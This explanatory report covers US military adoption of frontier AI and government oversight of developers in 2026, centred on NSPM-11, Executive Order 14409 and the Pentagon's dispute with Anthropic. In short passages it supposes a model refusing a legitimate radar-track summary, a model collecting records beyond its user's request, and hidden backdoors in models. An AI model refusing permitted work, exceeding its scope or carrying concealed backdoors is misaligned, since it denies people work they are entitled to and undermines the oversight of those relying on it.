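# Military Uses of Frontier AI and the National-Security Case for Government Oversight of Developers

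## Why governments both buy frontier AI and want to oversee it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known ones are large language models from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments want these models for their soldiers and intelligence analysts, and they also want to examine the models before other people can use them. President Donald Trump set out both aims in official documents in a single week of June 2026. The two aims can conflict because they involve the same few companies and sometimes the same model.

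### One model, many jobs

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is already in the text, an approach called self-supervision. The collection includes manuals, news reports and the source code of programs, and a model that predicts all of these well has learned a good deal about how people write them. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and the developer never has to build a logistics product or a hacking product.

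One model can do jobs that used to need separate software. It can draft this month's supply report from stock figures and last month's report, or sort a thousand intercepted messages by subject or urgency. It can also look for software flaws by reading code for places where the program will do something its author did not intend, such as accepting more input than the memory reserved for it can hold. If the user lets the model run programs, it can test whether a suspected flaw is real. According to the UA.News article *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) already runs GenAI.mil, which gives service members access to commercial models, and the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

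The ability to find security flaws is dual-use, because defenders can use it to repair systems and attackers can use it to break into them. This ability is harder to measure than the range of a missile, since what a frontier model can do depends partly on what its user connects it to. Vinh Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, warns that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent cyber tool inside an automated system with access to real networks. This makes it hard for buyers to know what they have bought, and even harder for officials to determine which models are dangerous.

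### Customer, protector and overseer

As a customer, a government wants the best models soon and wants to be sure they will keep working. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the national-security agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and to make sure that no supplier can disable or alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as relayed by Fudan University, ties the second demand to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

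The US government tries to protect American companies' AI technology from theft by foreign governments. Most of a model's value lies in its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. A slower method is distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the stronger model's outputs. Government Executive, in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), noted that Trump's June memorandum pairs faster adoption with defence against foreign theft. Help for willing companies includes threat intelligence, personnel vetting, better data-centre security, and joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weak points.

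As an overseer, the state wants to know what a model can do before it is widely available. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to the most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before its general release, usually to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

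The government's roles as overseer, military customer and protector can conflict. Suppose a new model finds an unknown flaw in networking software used by both American hospitals and a foreign air-defence unit. The overseer would want the software's maker and the hospitals to get the model quickly so they can fix the flaw. A military customer might prefer to leave it unfixed, because a repair would also protect the air-defence unit. The protector would want few outsiders to have the model, since each new partner is another place from which someone could steal it. Each position is reasonable, but no release schedule would satisfy all three.

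A developer also has reason to worry that its contract negotiations with one part of the government will affect how another part judges its next product. Anthropic has been in something like this position. While it has been in a dispute with the Pentagon, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that the administration also required it to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The two episodes may be unrelated, but a company in that position would certainly wonder whether they were connected.

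### Who does what

The Pentagon is the military customer. It has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, and official texts from 2026 call its head the Secretary of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The office's programmes continued unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

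The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The NSA thus has all three of the state's roles: it can exploit software flaws, it helps developers guard their models, and it sorts those models by how well they find flaws.

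The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, handles the civilian side. It issues binding security directives to federal agencies and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks as well as power grids. Trump put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

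Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and contains the government's AI testing centre. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that its job stayed more or less the same: evaluating models, mostly through voluntary agreements with their developers. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

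CAISSI is small for the work expected of it. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The report also cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there outright. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so the exact arrangement is uncertain, but both describe closer ties between CAISSI and the White House.

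These White House offices are the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force has also existed since October 2026, under Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models, is the body mentioned most often outside the United States. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to Associated Press figures, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers of its own.

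"Super intelligence" in these titles means artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order does not define SI that way. As Mondaq explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, SI has the existing statutory definition of AI, and older statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. A federal document on "SI frontier models" is therefore about the same products as one on frontier AI models.

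### From reporting duties to voluntary review

American oversight of frontier models began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safety filters to stop customers from using them.

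Biden's order drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Secretary to require developers to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests. It did not require developers to get permission before releasing anything.

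Until the Commerce Department produced better criteria, the reporting rules used computing power as a proxy for danger. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the general threshold for models in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical speed.

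The Commerce Department seems to have started with a mandatory survey of companies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2024) reading of a January 2024 White House statement that reporting had begun. In September the department proposed a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities.

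Biden's second instrument was National Security Memorandum 25, of 24 October 2024, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. It dealt with all three of the state's roles. Its full title, given in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, covers leadership in AI, national-security uses, and safety and trustworthiness. To protect the American AI sector, the memorandum made intelligence on competitors' operations against the sector a top-tier priority, as Mondaq noted in *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*. For oversight, it made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact in government and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models, while assigning nuclear risks to the Energy Department, according to AIP. The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before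 their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let it evaluate their models, as FedScoop pointed out.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the survey and the proposed rule. Voluntary testing continued, and the memorandum remained in effect until NSPM-11 replaced it on 5 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in the newer documents from AI safety, in the sense of making models behave in line with human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

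The method of selecting models also changed, from a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to a classified test of cyber capability. A developer could work out for itself whether a training run had passed the threshold, but it has to ask the government whether a model meets the classified test. However, the new test measures the capability that officials fear, to which computing power was only a rough guide.

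### The main events of 2026

- April: The testing centre now called CAISSI gains and loses a director within days.
- May: The White House postpones the signing of an order on frontier models. Drafts had asked for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology, in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with the period down to 30 days.
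- 5 June: Trump signs NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the national-security agencies.
- By 9 July: The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.
- August: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, as CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 29 September: Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence", and AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.
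- October: Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations, as TechRadar describes in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
- 3 November: Democrats win both chambers of Congress; Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, follow their plans for AI oversight.
- 2 December: The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA confirm that AI companies have made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but see no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers, in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.
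- 3 December: Signatories of the accord agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

There are four main views in the American debate. The first is that the armed forces should be free to put a model to any lawful use, with no veto for the supplier. The second is that a developer may refuse some military uses and still be a legitimate contractor. The third is that the government should examine the most capable models before release, under a voluntary arrangement with companies. The fourth rejects this voluntary arrangement, for opposing reasons. Some of its holders want Congress to make testing compulsory, while others want no review at all and doubt that the present system is as voluntary as it looks. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026),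 objects that a developer cannot decline the "covered frontier model" label. People can combine these views, as the Trump administration does in wanting both to use models for military purposes without supplier limits and to examine them before release.

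## The case for military access without supplier limits

People who want the armed forces to be free of supplier limits argue first that decisions about the use of force should rest with those who are accountable for them. American voters choose a president, the president and the Secretary of War give the orders, and commanders who break the law can lose their posts or face a court martial. Congress can cut off the money or change the rules. A software company is not part of this system, so voters cannot remove its managers if they forbid some military use of a model. The managers will also usually know less about an operation than the officers planning it, because much of it is secret. If several suppliers had different rules, a headquarters using three models would also have to work out which company permits which step of a plan.

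A model that may refuse requests also endangers the people relying on it. An air-defence crew, for example, might use one to summarise radar tracks and radio reports. A filter meant to stop customers from planning attacks might block the summary because the reports mention weapons and casualties. The crew would get no warning, because nobody can list in advance every request that a model will refuse. A company's ability to switch the model off from its own servers is a bigger worry, since every unit could lose it at once.

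Competition with rivals is another argument for access without supplier limits. In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The Pentagon's top AI officer made a related point in September when he called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). He was answering calls to slow AI development, but the same reasoning applies to limits on use, because restraint on one side helps the other. The argument is stronger against some limits than others. If Chinese staffs plan strikes faster with AI, an American supplier's ban on strike planning could lead to American deaths. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans weakens the armed forces much less against China.

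Some critics of the administration accept much of this argument. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, says experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to be accountable for military AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He doubts whether this White House will respect the checks that make such accountability real.

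### The January strategy

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, turned the argument into contract policy five months before Trump signed NSPM-11. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he told procurement officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause, also known as "all lawful uses", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

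Hegseth also wanted speed. Suppliers are to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release, and buyers are to treat this as a primary criterion. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the possible blockers. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

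### NSPM-11, part by part

Trump's memorandum of 5 June applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It has four "pillars". Adoption means getting frontier models to staff quickly. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source products to military and intelligence work. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. Accountability leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship of free speech and ideological bias.

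The assurance pillar contains the rule that matters most to suppliers, which bars disabling or degrading a system, or making "material" changes to it, without the government's approval. Agencies are to enforce this "through contractual clauses or other means". The rule has most effect where the supplier hosts the model or sends updates, because a model on a classified network with no link to the internet is already mostly out of its maker's reach. The rule fits awkwardly with Hegseth's 30-day target. A new version of a model is surely a material change, so it needs approval, and the faster officials want new versions, the less time they have to find out what has changed.

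As a penalty, Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the four pillars. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so a developer whose model is part of another firm's product is not exempt. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the contractor as at fault, or for convenience, which does not.

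Lawyers and reporters have read the termination rule in NSPM-11 as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) does. That reading is plausible given the dispute with Anthropic, although the words "any lawful use" do not appear in the memorandum and Trump did not list usage restrictions among the forbidden conduct. Much depends on what officials write into contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that she was waiting to see what the rule "looks like in a clause".

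An agency head can waive the termination rule for up to one year where national security requires it. The permitted reasons include operational need, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but section 3(b) does not require the agency head to tell Congress or the public.

Trump gave most of the remaining work one of two deadlines:

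- By 3 September (90 days): an update to the directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national-security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range.
- By 3 October (120 days): faster procurement from several suppliers, partnerships to protect developers from theft, shared data and model exchanges, a training curriculum, a reserve of outside experts, a risk-management strategy, and standard methods of testing and evaluation.

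It is unclear whether agencies finished most of these on time. Some would be hard to see even if finished, because the annex is classified and the testing methods go to the White House before any publication. The Pentagon did add models from two more suppliers to its main AI platform before the October deadline, as Trump wanted, but that deadline was for agencies to revise their buying procedures.

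### What the models are used for

Most of the well-documented use is office work. Staff use GenAI.mil to write job descriptions and reports to Congress, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that the Pentagon offers ChatGPT Mil for routine, document-heavy tasks and expects procurement and logistics staff to use Grok for Government for market research and supply-chain management.

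Soldiers and civilians also build agents, programs that use a model to carry out several steps of a task. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, gave two examples in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time needed to write a spot report, a brief account of an event as it happens, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the builder and measure time saved, not how often the output was wrong.

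The evidence for intelligence and combat uses comes more from plans and press reports. Under Agent Network, one of the seven priority projects in Hegseth's strategy, developers are to build agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Under another, Open Arsenal, they are to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". These are goals, and Hegseth allowed six months for a first demonstration. Breaking Defense has referred to the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. If those reports are right, military planning with a frontier model is already past the experimental stage.

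The newest models seem to matter most in cyber operations. Military Times reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spoke in June of the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find ways to exploit software flaws. The NSA is already using Mythos, according to Breaking Defense.

### How many people use them

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. The published figures have risen quickly, but they do not all count the same thing.

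- December 2025: about 80,000 monthly AI users, a figure that Michael gave six months later.
- February 2026: more than one million "unique users" since launch, in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- 23 April: more than 1.2 million "discrete users", as an official told a conference that DefenseScoop (2026) covered.
- 4 June: 1.5 million users, which Michael compared with the 80,000 of December.
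- Late June: more than 1.6 million personnel who "have used" the platform, according to the Department of War (2026).
- 31 August: 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 24 September: more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham.

The figures for February, April and late June are cumulative, so somebody who logged in once in January is still counted. Military Times presents Michael's June figure of 1.5 million in a comparison of monthly users, while The Next Web describes it as daily users. The daily version is hard to believe, because 1.5 million people sending one prompt each working day would send more than 30 million in a single month, and the department reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the platform's first six months.

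September's figure is the most impressive because it covers one week. It also implies that at least 300,000 people joined in under a month, unless the method of counting changed. That could have happened, since ChatGPT and Grok had just arrived. Two million would be about two-thirds of the workforce, close to the three-quarters that Michael expected by the end of the year. None of these figures measures how much difference the models make, since a person who uses one to polish a single email counts the same as a planner who works with one all day.

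### What the other developers accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The companies agreed to what the Pentagon called "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. TechRadar reports that Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose".

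The evidence on xAI, the maker of Grok, is less direct. The Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, almost eight weeks after Hegseth's deadline for the new clause, so xAI's contract should contain the clause. OpenAI had explained its own decision in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) by saying that the people responsible for defending the country should have access to AI.

"Any lawful use", "lawful operational use" and "any lawful government purpose" may mean the same thing in practice, or they may leave room for argument about what counts as operational or about technical safeguards that a developer keeps. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 guides the officials who negotiate, but the outcome "depends on the contract you write".

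Anthropic refused such terms over fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration moved to cancel its federal contracts. The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model is at odds with that move. Breaking Defense links it to the waiver rule, and the use would fit the permitted reasons well, since finding software flaws is central to the NSA's work. It is unclear whether anyone signed a formal waiver, which could last no more than a year.

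### Exclusive early access

Some supporters of military access want the Pentagon to have new models before anyone else. The computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum sets out a plan for this in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). He worries that Chinese developers can distil a model as soon as it is public, shrinking the American lead before the armed forces have finished building on the model. He cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

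Under Elbaum's plan, the Pentagon would station liaison officers inside the leading developers, where they could see what a model can do months before its release. If they saw a militarily important advance, the department would negotiate for a period of exclusive use. Its engineers would then adapt the model with fresh data from the field, add automated safety checks and build it into working systems. He treats the 30-day access in Executive Order 14409 as a precedent.

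The order has a rather different purpose, though. Michael described the 30 days as time to look for weaknesses in places such as electricity grids and public hospitals, which need repairs as soon as possible. An exclusive military period would make the people defending those places wait for the model. It would also help the military only if the Pentagon could use a new model quickly, and its record is mixed. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and service members got it on 31 August. If a classified combat system takes as long, the head start would have to last many months, and developers would want a lot of money for delaying their sales.

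### What "lawful" leaves open

"Any lawful use" sets a fixed boundary for many military applications. The law of armed conflict, for example, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whether or not a model helped to pick the target. The boundary is unclear where lawyers disagree about what the law allows or legislators have not yet addressed the technology.

Suppose an agency buys location records, shopping histories and social-media posts, and a model combines them into detailed profiles of a million Americans. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave a military example of the same mechanism in MeriTalk: from separate maintenance, supply and deployment records, a model could work out which units were about to have readiness problems, although no single document contained that assessment. In the surveillance case, each purchase may be legal, but the legality of the profiles is open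 to dispute. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says Congress should draw the line, rather than the developer, the executive branch or the courts.

Until Congress acts, the executive branch is the first to interpret the law, often in secret. It can also change some of the rules without Congress. Hegseth's board may waive requirements not set by statute, and the directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, which the department can revise. A use can therefore stay lawful after officials remove the internal rule that restricted it. A contract restriction stays until both parties agree to change it, which is why Hegseth dislikes such restrictions and some critics want them.

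Supporters reply that elected officials should be able to change policy, and that a gap in the law doesn't give a company the right to fill it. They seem right about who should decide, but their case is weaker on whether the government's internal checks are working now. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete by April. The vacancies don't prove that anyone has misused a model, but they leave few people in place to notice misuse.

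Outside checks may be getting weaker too. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, though that is standard wording in presidential memoranda. An executive order of 20 November is more worrying for an argument that relies on Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, it tells federal contractors to notify the White House at once of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials judge to be privileged. AI suppliers would be an obvious source for a committee trying to learn how the Pentagon uses their models.

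### Whether several suppliers remove the dependence

Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense, so the Pentagon had reason to fear losing it. Michael has since said that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". If one of the eight companies under agreement refused a task, the department could give the work to another, which weakens the case for forbidding usage restrictions altogether.

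Switching suppliers is harder than a list of eight names suggests. GenAI.mil seems to have relied on Google's Gemini for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok arrived. By June, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. Anyone who moves an agent to a different model should test it again, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Hegseth's strategy requires systems with replaceable parts, which should help with the engineering but will not remove the need for testing.

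The NSA's reported use of Mythos is stronger evidence of continuing dependence. The agency apparently still wanted that model even though it could turn to other suppliers and the government was trying to cut ties with Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the government well against the loss of an ordinary writing assistant, but less well when one company leads in a capability an agency badly needs. It would give no protection if every leading developer adopted the same restriction. The Pentagon's contract language guards against this, but only if companies sign.

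## The case for letting developers refuse some military uses

The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause binds only the companies that sign it, and Anthropic refused to sign. People who defend the refusal argue that a company may exclude a few uses from what it sells, and that a government that dislikes the terms may buy from someone else but should not punish the company for them. They accept that the armed forces, not companies, decide how to fight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said so publicly on 26 February 2026 and added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

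Part of the argument is that Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it go wrong, though officers know far more about warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 15 January email from Amodei to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that his proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to certify a lorry engine for aircraft without claiming a say in where the aircraft fly.

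The other part of the case is that, in ordinary commerce, no seller has to offer a product for every use, and a buyer who needs an excluded use can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

### Why these two uses

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, so the company did not object to military work in general.

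On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, such as building the profiles from purchased data discussed above. It also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask for a foreign suspect's contacts, and a model searching several databases by itself might return the records of every American who had stayed in the same hotel.

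In lethal autonomous warfare, an AI system carries out every step of an attack. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), drawing on the case file, describes how Claude would identify a target, determine that it met the criteria for attack, and launch the weapon. Anthropic thought Claude could not do this reliably, and a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed it.

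The objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, so it should lapse if tests show that a later model is good enough. The objection to surveillance is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse. Anthropic's expertise counts for less here, because knowing how Claude fails does not show where the limits of surveillance should lie. Its defenders have to rely on the seller's right to decline, or on the argument that somebody should maintain limits until Congress acts.

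Allowing exceptions is awkward too. Michael said under oath that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, treated this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate. A commander who needed an exception at night would still depend on someone at a company answering the phone, which is close to what Hegseth called a veto. Ruling out exceptions would avoid the phone call but make the limit absolute.

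### How the limits work

A developer can restrict a model in three ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that monitors for harmful activity and sometimes blocks it, or write a usage policy into the contract, which works only if the customer complies. The courts later disagreed about how much the difference between these methods matters.

Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has weaker controls than the commercial product. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but the software cannot block requests and Anthropic cannot see the scores. According to Lin's order, the ban on the two uses was purely contractual. Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor watch what the Pentagon did with the model. But the model still had principles trained into it, and the D.C. Circuit gave these much more weight.

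### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance while its restrictions were in force, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million. Pentagon officials recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

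The trouble started in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout. In public the two sides were less polite. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The break took ten days:

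- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei, praises Claude and calls his concerns understandable, but gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- 27 February: At 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth orders the designation and forbids the military's contractors to do any business at all with Anthropic.
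- 2 March: Michael writes a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a security threat.
- 3 March: Hegseth signs designations under two different statutes.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives the notices. The same morning Michael emails Amodei new contract language and says they are "very close".
- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and tells them to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

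A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Michael's memorandum based the designation partly on the technical risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, or hide biases and backdoors in it. Michael also cited the company's conduct, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" through the press and when one of its executives questioned a use of Claude in a military operation.

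The government's first technical argument failed. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Michael had sworn on 17 March that the company might well shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk in future versions. That narrower risk is at least technically possible, because a new version of Claude is a newly trained model and Anthropic controls the training.

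### What happened to contractors

Hegseth's post covered far more than military work. As worded, it required a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customer emails to stop doing one or the other. The government later admitted that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth never withdrew the order. Several law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

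More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Among civilian agencies, Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office cut off Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

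Contractors also had to work out whether the ban required them to rewrite any product the Pentagon already owned that their programmers had partly written with Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such cases, and that some would need to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

Anthropic, a party to the litigation, estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that Anthropic had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in her case on 26 March. But one of the two designations remained in force throughout, so the growth suggests that the company could withstand exclusion from Pentagon work alone. The ban on dealing with contractors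 was probably the greater threat.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, once in San Francisco and once in Washington, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The statutes also differ in wording, and those differences proved important.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
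| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Hearing for the supplier | The statute does not require one first | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency head may delay for an urgent security reason |
| Where to sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
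| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Both statutes require the Secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

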